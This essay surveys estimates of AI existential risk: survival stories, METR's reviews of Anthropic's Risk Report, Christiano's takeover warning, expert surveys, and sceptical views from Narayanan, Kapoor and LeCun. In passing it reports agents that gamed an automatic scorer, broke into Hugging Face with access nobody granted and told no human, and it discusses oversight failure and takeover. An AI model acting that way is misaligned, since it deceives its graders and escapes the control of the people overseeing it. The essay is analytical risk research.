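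| Story | Why people survive | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Barriers that hold for thousands of years |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Leaders who think the danger outweighs the benefits and can rely on rivals to stop too |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have no goal that destroying people would serve | Systems that are at least indifferent to people, even when both need the same resources |
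| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Detection and shutdown methods that almost never fail |

The technical plateau would require the least human action. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI might not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems with roughly human ability could control much of the economy and many weapons. To prevent that, progress would have to stop before AI reached roughly human ability.

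A serious accident might lead to a ban, but only if people saw clearly that an AI system caused it and that a small repair would not prevent the next one. The Hugging Face attack shows how easily the second condition can fail. OpenAI called it an outlier, and Recorded Future blamed the way people had managed the agents. Both explanations suggest repairs that would let development continue. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preventing a small accident could be harmful if that accident would have led to a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

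An AI system could be aligned in this weak sense without being benevolent. One that cared only about obscure mathematics, for example, might leave people alone. But a company couldn't sell such a system, so it would build another that took more interest in human affairs. The philosopher Rory Svarc has defended the alignment story against objections from Cappelen and colleagues. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than humans. They also note that even ordinary states pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years.

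Oversight suffers most from the long period. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in a thousand years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The risk over three years is only 0.3%. A safeguard could therefore work very well for one generation and still fail in the long run, unless people kept improving it faster than AI became more dangerous.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. An optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three.) Cappelen and colleagues think anyone who wants to keep the risk below 5% has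 to be surprisingly confident in the stories. For example, if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance, alignment and oversight must together have at least a 75% chance of saving people in the remaining cases.

This method has the same weakness as Carlsmith's, since the stories may not fail independently. For example, fierce competition between countries could both prevent a ban and lead companies to neglect oversight.

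It also defines survival broadly. Cappelen and colleagues count people as survivors if AI systems control politics but leave individuals a good deal of freedom in their private lives. If disenfranchisement makes a social order destructive, those people could still be living under one. The probability of a destructive order could therefore be higher than any of these figures, even for someone who accepts them all.

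### Low risk in July, high risk within three years

The most detailed recent judgements concern particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

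In October, METR reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

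The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because it affects whether models will stay safe as they improve. A model that is safe because it shares people's goals may remain safe, but one that is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage loses some of that protection with each improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, gives a reason to expect fast improvement. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

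Paul Christiano was much more alarmed that month. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

One listener might take "high" to mean 10% and another 60%. The mechanism is easier to assess. The July agents spent days trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is good evidence that models try to game their grading but much weaker evidence that this would grow into control of a country. Christiano's warning is compatible with METR's finding because METR was judging the models of July 2026, while Christiano was talking about everything companies might build by late 2029.

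### What surveys can and can't tell us

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. Together, the experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. It was 10% when the question specified that this happened because people were unable to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many of the answers were not careful calculations.

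More recent surveys cover timing and worry more than takeover. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened during the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Those dates may be too late. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

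Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But someone can be very concerned about a 2% risk, so the poll is weak evidence of how likely Americans think that outcome is.

The heads of some AI companies have given higher figures than most of the experts in the 2023 survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25% for p(doom), the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They know their own systems well, but they also benefit when investors believe AI will be extremely powerful.

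### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because once a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products and people have to change how they work. This takes longest where mistakes can kill someone, as in hospitals.

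They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system controls only what people connect it to, and that people can limit it through audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, whatever its goals are. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself on less important work before anyone let it run something important, and that one that took instructions disastrously literally would fail early. They don't give their own probability of doom because they think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

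Their position is less dismissive than its name suggests. In November 2025 they co-wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that AI with fully general human abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future.

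The events of 2026 support part of this view. Ordinary precautions, such as keeping passwords secret and acting on the warning signs in June, would have made the Hugging Face attack much harder.

But the agents also obtained access that nobody had given them, which weakens the argument that AI will have power only where people choose to grant it. The idea that systems will prove themselves first also has a problem. Mythos 5 did not attack because it took its instructions too literally, so a system like it might pass many early tests.

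These incidents provide little evidence about how quickly governments and companies will hand over important work to AI, which is the central question in Narayanan and Kapoor's case. If they are right that this will take decades, a sudden seizure of power becomes less likely, because there will be fewer automated institutions to capture. The slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen, since it would also take decades, but people would have more time to respond to it.

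### LeCun's case for gradual progress

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is sceptical for different reasons. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and has founded a company to develop systems that learn how the physical world works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the case he made in a 2024 podcast interview. LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time to develop safety measures. He also expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and new methods to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody would gain a lasting advantage. He has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than from intelligence, so machines need not have it.

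The July agents fit this last point quite well. They showed no wish to rule anyone, but they broke into a company because doing so seemed useful for passing a test.

The idea that good AI systems will stop bad ones looks weaker after 2026, because none of the July agents told a human what was happening. LeCun could reply that these were nearly all copies of one model, whereas a personal assistant would belong to the person it protected. That difference would matter, and the incident doesn't test it.

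Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days and recovered, as LeCun would expect. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose argument Koçak and colleagues contrast with LeCun's, would not be reassured. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of serious errors forever. He also argues that humanity gets no second chance after an existential failure. Recovering from many small failures shows only that people can learn from accidents that leave them in charge.

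### Disputes about causes, facts and words

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and largely agree about what present technology can do. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues, who first released their study in December 2025, found this pattern typical of disagreements about existential risk. They used several language models to extract arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the source of each disagreement.

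| What the two sides disagreed about | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| What is true now | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 11% |
| What words mean (the remainder) | About 4% |

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and language models also classified each disagreement by type. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but their review covered the extraction, not the classification.

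The small share for definitions is surprising, given how much philosophers argue about whether machines have goals. It may be too small, because speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated and the models had to infer them. A dispute about agency can also look like one about causes. Suppose one guest claims that AI will resist shutdown because it has goals, and another that it won't because it has no desires. They may only mean different things by "wanting", even though they seem to disagree about what will happen. At least one of the three philosophers behind the survival stories believes that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, literally have beliefs and desires, but their four stories don't depend on this view.

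*The Economics of p(doom)* describes a similar division between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and expect little danger, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect a lot. Whether people can control an AI system matters much more than whether they call it a tool or an agent. For example, a system that runs a power grid and can't be switched off is dangerous even if everyone calls it a tool.

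People who agree that AI will be extremely powerful can also disagree about who will hold the power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three groups. One expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, another expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and a third expects AI to replace many workers without overturning the existing economic and political order. The first two groups make similar forecasts about AI's capabilities. They differ mainly on whether its makers can control it, and therefore on whether anyone would have directed the harmful social order that resulted.

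Suppose two researchers read the messages that the July agents exchanged. One calls the agents a conspiracy, and the other calls them text predictors repeating what people do in stories. If only the second expects the agents to stop when told the story is over, the two researchers disagree about facts.
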